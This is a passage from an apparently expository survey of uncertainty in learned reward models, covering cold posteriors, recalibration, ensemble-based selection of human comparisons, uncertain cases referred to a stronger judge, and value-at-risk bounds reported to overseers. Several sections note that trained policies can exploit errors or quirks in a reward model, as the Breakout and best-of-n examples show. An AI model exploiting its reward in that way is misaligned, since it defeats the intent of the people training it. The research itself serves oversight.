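| Prior precision λ (linear layer) | Intervals grow without limit wherever the comparisons give no evidence | All rewards and intervals shrink to zero, so the model is certain that people are indifferent |
| Width multiplier k (all methods) | The model becomes a point estimate and every prediction is confident | All intervals overlap, no prediction is confident, and the interval test detects no errors |
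| Pull toward initial weights (ensembles) | Members are free to converge on the same answer, so their disagreement may be too small | Members stay close to their random starting points, so their disagreement does not reflect the evidence |
| Centring of rewards (ensembles) | Each member can add its own constant to the scores, which inflates the disagreement | The scores in each pair must cancel out, even if this makes the model fit people's choices less well |
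| Dropout rate (dropout sampling) | Every repetition gives the same reward, so the uncertainty is zero | Most of the embedding disappears and the rewards are mostly noise |

The researchers' search gave little guidance on these settings. For the ensemble of small networks, the best strength for the pull toward the initial weights ranged from 0 to 1, again the whole range they tried. They call centring crucial, but the best settings they found for some starting models left it off.

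### Priors on neural networks and the cold posterior effect

People can hold beliefs about rewards, for example that longer answers are not always better. But a neural network's prior is over its weights, and in *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) consider it nearly impossible to translate such a belief into a prior on weights. Developers usually choose a bell curve as the prior for convenience.

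A developer might choose a small λ to express ignorance, but such a prior can imply a strong belief that people's choices are predictable. For the linear layer with λ = 0.01, the difference in reward between two responses whose embeddings are one unit apart has a prior standard deviation of 10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives a probability of about 65% that people would choose the same response at least 99 times out of 100.

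One sign that these priors are wrong is the cold posterior effect. Researchers can sharpen or flatten a posterior by choosing a temperature T:

P_T(θ | D) ∝ [P(D | θ) · P(θ)]^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, values below 1 sharpen it, and as T approaches zero only the MAP estimate remains. If the prior and likelihood are right, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. However, according to van der Vaart and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that neural-network classifiers performed better at temperatures below 1. Wenzel's group blamed the priors, while later researchers blamed the likelihoods or training on altered copies of the data.

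Van der Vaart and colleagues found the same effect in deep Q-learning, where a neural network learns the values of actions by trial and error. Their agent repeatedly drew a set of weights from its posterior and played as if those weights were right. In four simplified Atari games, lower temperatures gave better results, even in the game for which they had tuned the other settings at T = 1. A sharpened posterior should have hurt the agent, because it explores less when it is less uncertain. In a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of MAP estimates also beat the full posterior.

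They then looked at the weights of networks trained without a Bayesian method on 18 tasks. Extreme weights were more common than a bell curve would predict, and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted much better. (This distribution is unrelated to the Laplace approximation.) Using a Laplace prior improved the agent at T = 1 with almost no extra computation. A prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks did better still and almost closed the gap with the MAP estimate in three of the four games. At T = 0, changing the prior made little difference. This is good evidence that the bell-curve prior was part of the problem and that a better prior mainly helps a system that uses the whole posterior.

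The likelihood was wrong too. Prediction errors are usually modeled as a bell curve, but statistical tests rejected this in every environment. With an error distribution fitted to each game, T = 1 beat T = 0 in three games, and in the fourth the agent learned nothing. The more realistic likelihood therefore removed the advantage of the MAP estimate but did not improve the results, since all of these agents did worse than those with only an improved prior.

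Sharpening a posterior can help when a poor prior spreads probability over many bad networks, because it shifts probability towards those that fit the evidence best. It does harm when the evidence is misleading. In the habit example, T = 0.1 would have turned odds of 4,784 to 1 for the wrong preference into more than 10^36 to 1. These findings are therefore consistent with the earlier case for tempering, which flattens a posterior when the human model may be wrong. Also, the Q-learning agents received their rewards directly instead of inferring them from people, and van der Vaart and colleagues measured how well the agents played, not whether their intervals were calibrated. A cold posterior that performs well is a reason to look for a better prior or likelihood, but not to report narrower intervals to an overseer.

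### When a recalibrated point estimate is enough

A developer can also train a single reward model and correct its probabilities afterwards using fresh labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) compares this approach with a Bayesian one for process reward models, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. Researchers can check these estimates by having a language model finish the solution 16 times and counting the correct answers, but they cannot check estimates of a person's reward function this way.

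Their Bayesian model has 20 small output networks on one language model, each with a fixed random network added to keep them different. Another network predicts how much weight to give each output network for a given partial solution, based on which ones best explained held-out results. A final adjustment, the same one as in Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula, shifts weight towards the lower estimates, because reward models tend to overestimate success when a weaker language model has to finish the solution. The system outputs the weighted average, so it uses its posterior only to compute a better point estimate.

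The researchers also used a cold posterior, setting the temperature for the member weights to 0.05, which counts each observed success or failure 20 times. Suppose two members predict success rates of 75% and 50%, and 12 of 16 attempts succeed. Bayes' rule favours the first member by about 8 to 1, but at this temperature the odds are more than 10^18 to 1. In practice the weights are less extreme, because the network has to predict them without seeing the results. The researchers tried four temperatures, all of 0.1 or less. They did not report results for the ordinary posterior (T = 1), so the experiment cannot show how it would have done.

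For the comparison, they trained on 80% of the data and kept 20% for calibration, with new labels from the language model that they would use in testing. The alternatives to the Bayesian model were:

- temperature scaling, which makes all probabilities more or less extreme by a single fitted amount;
- isotonic regression, which fits a curve from old probabilities to new ones that never slopes downwards;
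- histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the success rate of calibration cases that had similar probabilities;
- quantile regression, which retrains the model to predict a range for the success rate.

The table gives averages over four sets of visual reasoning problems. The last column shows how often the answer was correct when each model chose the best of 16 solutions.

| Method | Mean squared error | Expected calibration error | Correct answers |
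|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.290 | 54.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.237 | 0.280 | 55.1% |
| Histogram binning | 0.279 | 0.297 | 54.4% |
| Quantile regression | 0.167 | 0.187 | 56.0% |
| Bayesian model | 0.123 | 0.126 | 56.8% |

The Bayesian model was clearly the best calibrated, but it gave only slightly more correct answers than the others. The three simplest corrections did worse than an ordinary uncorrected model, which had a squared error of 0.209. That model had trained on all the data, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that corrections that suited the calibration problems did not suit the test problems, which came from different sources.

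The results do not show that a posterior was necessary. The simple corrections use only the model's probability, while quantile regression and the Bayesian model also use the embedding, so they can apply different corrections to different kinds of problem. Quantile regression achieved more than half of the Bayesian model's improvement over isotonic regression. The labels also mattered. In Qiao and colleagues' main experiment, where the held-out labels came from older language models, the same Bayesian method had a squared error of 0.173.

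A recalibrated point estimate is probably enough when a developer only needs to predict choices, has fresh labels, and expects new cases to resemble the labelled ones. If the developer needs intervals, conformal prediction can supply them without a prior. It uses labelled cases to set the width so that the intervals contain the truth at a chosen rate on average, such as 90% of cases. This method also requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, and it needs labels for the quantity the interval covers, so it works for choices but not for a person's true reward function.

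Recalibration does little to prevent overoptimization. If a correction preserves the order of the scores, best-of-n sampling still picks the same response, even if that response exploits an error in the reward model. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose between answers, for example by giving every answer a 70% chance of being right when 70% of them are. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding for language models, whose confidence scores can be well calibrated overall but poor at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

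Nor can a simple recalibration show where more evidence would help, because the corrected probability still does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

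## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for: a point estimate with an ensemble beside it

Knowing where more evidence would help is most useful when people have to supply it, because human comparisons take time. Ordinary training uses many of them on pairs of responses whose outcome the reward model could already predict. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a point estimate of the reward trains the language model, while an ensemble of 100 small networks picks the pair of responses to compare. The ensemble never changes the reward that the language model trains on, so the system needs no penalty for uncertainty.

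### One training step

The language model is an instruction-tuned version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. The reward model starts as a copy of it, with a small output network in place of the usual output layer. The ensemble members are additional small output networks that take the same embedding as input, and they add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

Training goes through the prompts in batches of 64. For each batch, the system takes five steps:

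1. It samples 16 responses to each prompt from the current language model, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. Every ensemble member predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response in each pair to the other. The system computes the variance of these 100 predictions.
3. It submits the pair with the largest variance and receives a choice.
4. It adjusts the point estimate, including the large network underneath, to make the 64 choices more probable. It then adjusts each ensemble member separately, leaving the large network fixed.
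5. It uses the point estimate to train the language model.

In the last step, the training signal for a response y compared with y′ is

p(y over y′) − ½ + ε

where p is the point estimate's prediction. A positive signal makes y more probable. The system applies the signal to the submitted pair and to the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, then to responses to another 64 prompts, which it chooses by score alone. The small constant ε is there because earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding it prevented the collapse.

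The variance separates questions that look identical to a point estimate. Suppose the ensemble splits into two halves that make these predictions:

| Pair of responses | Half the members | Other half | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| An unfamiliar style and a familiar one | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.16 |
| A correct answer and a wrong one | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
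| A good answer and nonsense | 95.3% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 0.0005 |

The average prediction is 50% for both the equally good answers and the unfamiliar style, but only the question about style would teach the system much. A rule that looks for predictions near 50%, like one of the baselines in *CoAct* (2026), would rate the two pairs the same. In the last row, the two halves' estimates of the difference in reward are 3 and 6, a large disagreement that hardly affects the predicted choice. Using choice probabilities also removes the problem of arbitrary reward baselines.

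### What the fixed random networks do

To stop the members from agreeing about responses unlike any that people have compared, each member z adds together two networks:

r_z(x, y) = prior_z(x, y) + learned_z(x, y)

The prior network has random weights that training never changes. Training adjusts only the learned network, until the sum fits the choices.

Suppose that, for some pair of responses, one member's prior network gives a reward difference of 2 and another's gives −1. If the learned networks contribute nothing yet, the two members predict that people will pick the first response 88% and 27% of the time. Now suppose people compare this pair many times and pick the first response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1. After training, the learned networks contribute −1 and 2, so both members predict 73%. For a pair unlike anything in the data, the learned networks aren't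 trained to cancel the prior networks' random differences, so the members still disagree.

The random functions therefore act as samples from a prior, but the trained members are not accurate samples from the posterior. As Asghari and colleagues describe the system, all members learn from the same answers. Exact sampling would also require randomly changing the answers each member sees, to represent the noise in those answers. The effect can be calculated for a single unknown reward with a prior variance of 1, if all distributions are bell curves and each member balances its prior correctly against the evidence. When the correct posterior variance is V, the ensemble's variance is V², so it is 0.25 instead of 0.5, or 0.01 instead of 0.1.

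### What the tenfold gain consists of

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched the win rate that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000. Both win rates were against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

The experiment used a reward model in place of people. This model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. Its choices were sampled from the Bradley–Terry formula, the same model of human choice that the system assumed. The reward model was also used to calculate the final win rates, so if the language model had learned to exploit one of its quirks, that would have counted as an improvement.

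The tenfold gain comes partly from online training. In the offline version, all the comparisons concern responses from the starting model, and the reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the language model away from them. Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version without an ensemble, which used the constant ε and sampled 16 responses per prompt but picked the pair at random. This version did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by variance improved results much further. The gap between the two online versions is the best measure of what uncertainty contributed, because giving the version without an ensemble a larger output network did not help. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves but don't give a separate number for how many comparisons the use of uncertainty saved.

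They also tested periodic training, which retrains both models from scratch after every 400 batches. The newsletter review *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* says that periodic and plain online training both helped without closing the gap. At 20,000 comparisons, however, periodic training could not yet have helped, because the first retraining comes after 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons.

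Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with a million comparisons matching offline training on a billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the formula

win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to each curve, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. With only 200,000 training prompts and one comparison for each, the offline projection extends 5,000 times beyond the data. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every time. If 20,000 comparisons match exactly 200,000, a thousandfold gain at a million requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the new system as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain would be about 230.

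### Smaller tests of the same idea

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, isolated the effect of uncertainty more cleanly. It kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model, which then chose the best of 100 responses. The uncertainty came from an ensemble of 10 small networks, and a larger Gemini model again simulated the people. The best method matched the performance of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs with about a tenth as many comparisons. It also did much better than the best method that used a point estimate to choose pairs.

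The best method was double Thompson sampling, which picks a random ensemble member and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats this with other members until one gives a different response to compare. Picking the pair with the largest variance worked very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used comparisons on responses already known to be poor. The 2026 system nevertheless uses the largest variance, and Asghari and colleagues report no comparison with Thompson sampling. The weakness may matter less there because the 16 candidates come from a language model that keeps improving, so fewer of them are poor.

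Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, replaced the ensemble with a Laplace approximation over the last layer of a 70-million-parameter model. Their method samples from the posterior to find a promising response, then picks a rival for its strength, its uncertainty or a mix of the two. With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of test choices, against 56.1% with random pairs. With 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but these come from a single run in which random pairs did worse than they had with less data. The 63.5% came from the setting that ignored uncertainty when picking the rival. Another reward model supplied the choices, and Cercola and colleagues did not test a language model trained on the result.

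A better posterior does not always make choosing questions more worthwhile. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, studied simulated robots and mazes, with small reward networks and only 60 questions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a bell-curve posterior over 200 directions in the space of network weights. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter moves the mean by

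K · (answer − predicted probability)

where K is larger when the posterior is wide and the question bears on the uncertain weights. The method can therefore update on one answer without retraining on the earlier ones, and it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble.

Zhou and Biyik chose each question for its expected information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0.53 bits for the unfamiliar style in the earlier table and zero for the equally good answers. The next table shows how much this rule improved on choosing questions at random, measured by the normalised area under the learning curve. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the rule made no difference.

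| Method | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling over the last layer | 0.03 | Below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout sampling | −0.02 | 0.825 |

When both methods chose their questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Choosing questions had raised PreferenceEKF's score by 0.01, which suggests it would have beaten that ensemble even with random questions. The posterior seems to have helped mainly by letting PreferenceEKF learn more from each answer. PreferenceEKF also had the lowest expected calibration error in a test on one task, although its performance was sensitive to all three of its noise settings. One of these sets the noise variance of every answer to 0.07, but the true variance of an evenly balanced choice is 0.25, so the filter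 gives close choices more than three times the weight it should.

With real answers from crowd workers, none of the five methods did better by choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the workers had different preferences, which a posterior for a single person cannot represent. Policies trained on the different reward models also performed about equally well, even though some of those models predicted choices better than others.

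*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises a similar doubt for language models. It tests whether a rule for choosing comparisons consistently beats choosing them at random. The rule picks prompts where the language model is uncertain, then filters pairs of responses by the difference in their estimated rewards. Responses sampled from a strong current model may already be varied and relevant enough that selection adds little. But neither part of the rule measures disagreement about the reward, so the result is compatible with the gain from DeepMind's ensemble.

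### Why ranking questions needs less accuracy than stating a probability

The DeepMind system uses its variances only to pick the pair with the largest variance among the 120 for a prompt, so it would pick the same pair if every variance were four times too small. The ensemble in the V² example would also rank two rewards correctly by uncertainty, since 0.25 is more than 0.01 just as 0.5 is more than 0.1.

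An overseer who read an interval from that ensemble would be badly misled. For the reward with a correct variance of 0.1, the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.32, and its 90% interval would contain the truth only about 40% of the time. A badly chosen question does less harm, because the answer is still evidence and the system learns from it as it would from a random question. The system also has to ask one question per prompt whatever the variances are, whereas the travel assistant in the first section needed to know how large its uncertainty was to decide whether to ask at all.

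Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the kind of uncertainty needed for ranking. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, the ensemble and the point estimate predicted single choices about equally well after 40,000 comparisons, but the ensemble was much better at predicting choices jointly. In the unfamiliar-style example, both models give a 50% chance that one person prefers the style. The point estimate also gives a 50% chance that two people agree, while the ensemble gives 82%, because it puts most of its probability on nearly everyone liking the style or nearly everyone disliking it.

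The order still has to be roughly right, and several things can upset it:

- Rules that combine an estimated reward with its uncertainty need the two to be on the same scale. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, computes a lower and an upper bound for each response before choosing a pair, and widening all the bounds can change which pair looks best.
- A system can measure uncertainty about one comparison and then ask about another. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study a method that favours two poor responses because it is unsure how each compares with a good one, but then compares the poor responses with each other. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL weight of 0.1, they prove at least a 16% chance that it stays well short of the best policy for about 11,000 rounds. DeepMind's rule avoids this mismatch by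 computing the variance for the pair it will submit, provided the good response is among the 16.
- Members can share an error, as the earlier ensembles did about lists, and the system then has no reason to ask about it. Online training offers some protection, since a comparison chosen for another reason may happen to include a list, but only while the language model still produces some plain answers.

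### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also be used to choose which judge answers a comparison. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast model with 8 billion parameters to compare responses, and sends the comparisons that model is uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers. The fast model predicts the difference in reward directly, so it has no arbitrary baseline. Its epistemic uncertainty comes from a Laplace formula like the one for the linear layer in the previous section, with the factor p(1 − p) included. Xu and colleagues ignore aleatoric uncertainty when deciding what to send, because a stronger judge cannot settle a question on which people disagree.

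The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when they sent the same number of comparisons by uncertainty or at random.

| Share sent to the judge | Sent by uncertainty | Sent at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The judge took longer over the uncertain comparisons, but choosing by uncertainty still gave better accuracy in about the same time. Sending the judge 24.1% of comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and was 1.5 points more accurate than sending 42.5% at random, which took 541 seconds.

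The benefit for language-model training was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, a model trained with the fast model alone won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending 18.3% of the training comparisons to the judge, chosen by uncertainty, raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar share at random gave 28.5%. Sending fewer at random gave 26.5%, worse than never using the judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

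A developer with a fixed number of calls only needs to rank comparisons by uncertainty, as when choosing which questions to ask people. With a fixed threshold, the size of the uncertainty matters too. The same threshold led to calls for 42.5% of the RewardBench comparisons but only 9.0% of those in language-model training.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, sets a stricter requirement for AI judges that are often weaker than the systems they oversee and that ask for guidance when they need it. Such a judge should have calibrated uncertainty about what the most reliable available form of oversight would conclude, and the plan notes that language models report their own uncertainty unevenly. Ranking decisions by uncertainty and referring a fixed share of them would not be enough. If a new kind of prompt made half of a judge's decisions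 unreliable, referring the most uncertain tenth would still leave the judge to make most of the unreliable decisions alone.

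## Reporting a bound on how badly a learned policy could do

An overseer deciding whether to use a learned policy needs to know how badly it could perform. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum use a posterior over reward functions to bound, with a given confidence, how much worse a policy is than the best policy under the demonstrator's reward function. Their example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound is too high, the robot asks for more demonstrations before anyone puts it to work.

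### From posterior samples to a bound

The method has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, find the best policy and subtract the value of the learned policy from its value. The difference is the learned policy's loss, or regret, if that reward function is the true one.
3. Sort the losses and find the one that 95% of them do not exceed. Statisticians call this quantile the value at risk.
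4. Move a few places further up the list, in case the sample happened to miss some of the high losses.

For a quantile q and 95% confidence, the position in the sorted list is

k = N · q + 1.645 · √(N · q · (1 − q)) − ½, rounded up

Doubling every reward would double the loss, so Brown and Niekum first scale the reward weights until their absolute values add up to one.

The shortcut and detour from the section on inverse reward design give an example without that scaling. The shortcut is worth −4 plus the lava weight, which is uniformly distributed from −10 to 10, and the detour is worth −8. If the lava weight is −9, the shortcut is worth −13 and loses 5 compared with the detour. If the weight is above −4, the shortcut loses nothing. The weight has a 5% chance of being below −9, so the 95% value at risk is 5. With 100 samples, the formula gives k = 99, and the robot reports the 99th-smallest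 loss, which is about 5.6 on average. Any bound of this kind needs at least 59 independent samples. With fewer, even the largest sampled loss has more than a 5% chance of being below the true quantile.

The resulting report contains two percentages, a quantile and a confidence level. The quantile reflects uncertainty about the principal's preferences, with at most 5% of the posterior probability on reward functions under which the policy loses more than the bound. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error in the computation, and drawing more samples reduces the margin it requires.

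Value at risk also does not depend on the size of losses beyond the quantile. A 4% chance that the shortcut wrecks the robot would raise the bound only from 5 to 5.8, however expensive the robot is. CVaR, which averages the worst cases, would include the full cost.

A low bound on loss does not mean a low risk of harm either. The detour is never worth less than −8, but its value at risk is 13, because the robot would miss a shortcut worth 5 if the lava weight were 9. An overseer who compared the bounds on loss for the two routes would choose the shortcut, even though it could be worth as little as −14. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters needs a bound on the return or on the probability of harm.

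### Tests against earlier bounds

Earlier researchers had derived formulas for how many demonstrations guarantee that the loss stays below a given limit for any reward function. Brown and Niekum compared their method with a formula published by Syed and Schapire in 2008, using 200 random grid maps with 81 cells and eight kinds of terrain.

| Demonstrations | Average amount by which the new bound exceeded the true loss | Syed and Schapire's bound |
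|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The new bound was at least as high as the actual loss in 98% of trials. The older formula gave no bound below 10 in any row, which is uninformative because no policy on these maps can lose more than 10. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would take 23,146 demonstrations for the older formula to give a bound of 0.94. The version of the formula printed in their appendix gives about half that number, which is still far more than anyone would provide.

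Much of this improvement comes from stronger assumptions. The new bound holds only on average over the prior, whereas the older formula holds for every reward function. The simulations also drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. After one demonstration, the 90% and 95% bounds failed more often than average for worse policies, which an overseer most needs to catch. After nine demonstrations, the bounds were correct more than 95% of the time, even for policies that took the wrong action in over three quarters of the states.

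A driving simulation shows why the method ignores improbable reward functions. Using one demonstration of safe driving, Brown and Niekum bounded the loss of three policies. They also computed a worst-case bound over all reward functions, including those that fit the demonstration badly.

| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-risk bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
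| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last. The demonstrator had used all the lanes, so a reward function that depends only on lanes could make a preference for the right lane look very bad. Such a reward function has little weight in the posterior because it does not explain why the demonstrator avoided other cars.

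### Asking where the bound is highest

A robot can also use the bound to choose its questions. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot computes the value at risk for each starting state, asks what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, and updates the posterior. It stops asking when this maximum falls below a threshold.

Under an older rule, the robot asked about states where the expert's action was hardest to predict. On one map, every route from the right-hand side crossed blue cells, so learning more about blue could not change the robot's route from there. The robot still asked about one of those states under the older rule, but under the new rule it asked about a state next to a yellow cell. On maps with few informative states, asking at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss close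 to zero.

Brown and colleagues also taught a robot to set a table. Here they measured loss as the distance between where the robot would put a vase or spoon and where the demonstrator would put it. An overseer can understand this measure without knowing about reward functions. In simulated trials, the bound stayed above the largest actual error and tightened as the robot received more demonstrations.

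*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the state with the highest possible loss is not always the best one to ask about, because the loss may come from a decision further along the route. Its method instead selects the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether the policy's actions are wrong. The paper proves a limit on the average number of demonstrations needed before the posterior probability of a loss above ε falls below δ.

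That limit is extremely loose. For 100 states, four actions, a discount rate of 0.9, β = 4 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on 100-state maps with the same β, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the 0.1 targets within 50 demonstrations. The value-at-risk rule was slower on those maps but did about as well on others where the robot could start anywhere. In practice, then, the assurance comes from checking the posterior after each demonstration, and the theorem guarantees only that the process will eventually finish.

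### Policies that exploit the learned reward

For an Atari game, solving the planning problem for a single posterior sample could take more than ten hours of training. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided this by learning from ranked demonstrations, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the total reward of each demonstration and requires no planning. They also kept all but the last layer of the reward network fixed, which makes the reward a weighted sum of 64 learned features. Their method, Bayesian REX, drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

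Finding the best policy for every sampled reward function would reintroduce the planning problem, so they bounded the return itself. Their lower bound is the return that a policy exceeds under 95% of the samples.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | True game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of four partly trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
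| Breakout, best of four partly trained policies | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In Beam Rider, a player that does nothing survives until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps, so even a small predicted reward per step adds up to a high mean return. The lower bound shows that this policy could do badly, because some plausible reward functions penalize each of those steps.

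In Breakout, the bound misleadingly ranked the policy with by far the highest score below the one that never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues think this happened because the successful policy hit rows of bricks that no demonstrator had reached. A low bound shows that the evidence does not support a policy, but a person has to check whether the policy is exploiting the reward or has found a better way to play. When the researchers added one game by each of these two policies to the rankings, the lower bound rose to 289.1 for the successful policy and fell to −13.5 for the one that never releases the ball.

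### Deciding that the robot has seen enough

An overseer who sets a limit on the loss needs a meaningful unit to measure the loss in. Brown, Cui and Niekum suggested dividing the loss by the value of the best policy, so that a robot could report being within 5% of the best. But this percentage depends on the reward function's arbitrary baseline. If the best policy is worth 100 and the learned one 95, the loss is 5%, but adding 100 to both values makes it 2.5%.

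Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by comparing the learned policy with random behaviour as well:

normalised loss = (best − learned) / (best − random)

A loss of 0% means the policy is as good as the best one, and 100% means it is no better than acting at random. The robot asks for demonstrations until the 95% value at risk falls below a limit the user sets.

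In simulations, this rule was more reliable than stopping once the policy no longer changed. A policy can stop changing just because several demonstrations in a row conveyed the same thing. Holding back some demonstrations to test the policy was about as reliable as this rule but required more demonstrations.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots to cross a grid and to drive, with a loss limit of 30%. The table shows the share of states in which they had to demonstrate an action, and their rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the final policy matched what they wanted.

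| Stopping rule | Grid: states shown | Grid: rating | Driving: states shown | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the loss | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-back demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The study is therefore good evidence that the rule saves people work, but only weak evidence that they prefer the resulting policies. Ratings also test the bound only indirectly, since a policy rated 4 could have a loss above or below 30%.

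The participants made mistakes in 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations. In simulations, the robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The participants needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people choose more informative examples.

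Checking the bound after every demonstration adds a small risk that the robot will stop too early. It stops the first time the bound is below the limit, and each check is another chance for sampling error to make the bound too low. Drawing more posterior samples reduces this risk.

### Showing how the bound depends on its assumptions

All of these bounds come from a posterior, so they are only as reliable as its prior and its model of the human. Brown and Niekum tested different values of the assumed β with demonstrators who had a 20% chance of acting at random at each step. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. A value of 50 gave tighter bounds, which made the policy look better but were often below the true loss. They used a uniform prior throughout and left other priors to future work.

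A report could show this dependence by giving the bound under several priors and values of β. Suppose a robot plans to take a shortcut that saves its principal 4 units but crosses gravel, which the principal dislikes by an amount the robot does not know. The robot has seen the principal choose this shortcut over the detour once. The loss is the unknown amount minus 4, or zero if the amount is less than 4. The table gives the exact 95% value at risk, so it needs no margin for sampling error.

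| Prior for the cost of gravel | β = 0 (the choice is ignored) | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 20 | 15.0 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 40 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

A developer who assumed β = 1 and tried all three priors would get a bound of 1.5 every time and might conclude that it was robust. The other columns show that the bound depends on how much one choice reveals. If the principal is less reliable, with β = 0.2, the bound ranges from 5.1 to 14.0 depending on the prior. This gives the overseer a reason to measure the principal's reliability before arguing about the prior. Trinh and colleagues suggest doing so in a calibration stage before the demonstrations begin.

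The robot could also put a prior on β and report a single number, but the overseer would no longer see which assumption produced it. The values in the table's rows should get closer as relevant evidence accumulates. If they stay far apart, as they would for a feature that no demonstration has tested, the bound mostly restates the prior.

The table covers only anticipated errors. If the principal took the shortcut out of habit, the choice gives no evidence about gravel, and only the first column applies. Adding more values of β would not reveal this, so the report should also state what behaviour the human model leaves out.

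### The worst hypothesis that is still plausible

When an action could be dangerous, an overseer may care more about whether it will cause harm than about its loss compared with the best policy. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking an action if a bound on its probability of harm is too high. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence, one of which is correct. A majority vote could miss the danger if the member with the correct theory is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is always at least as high as that member's.

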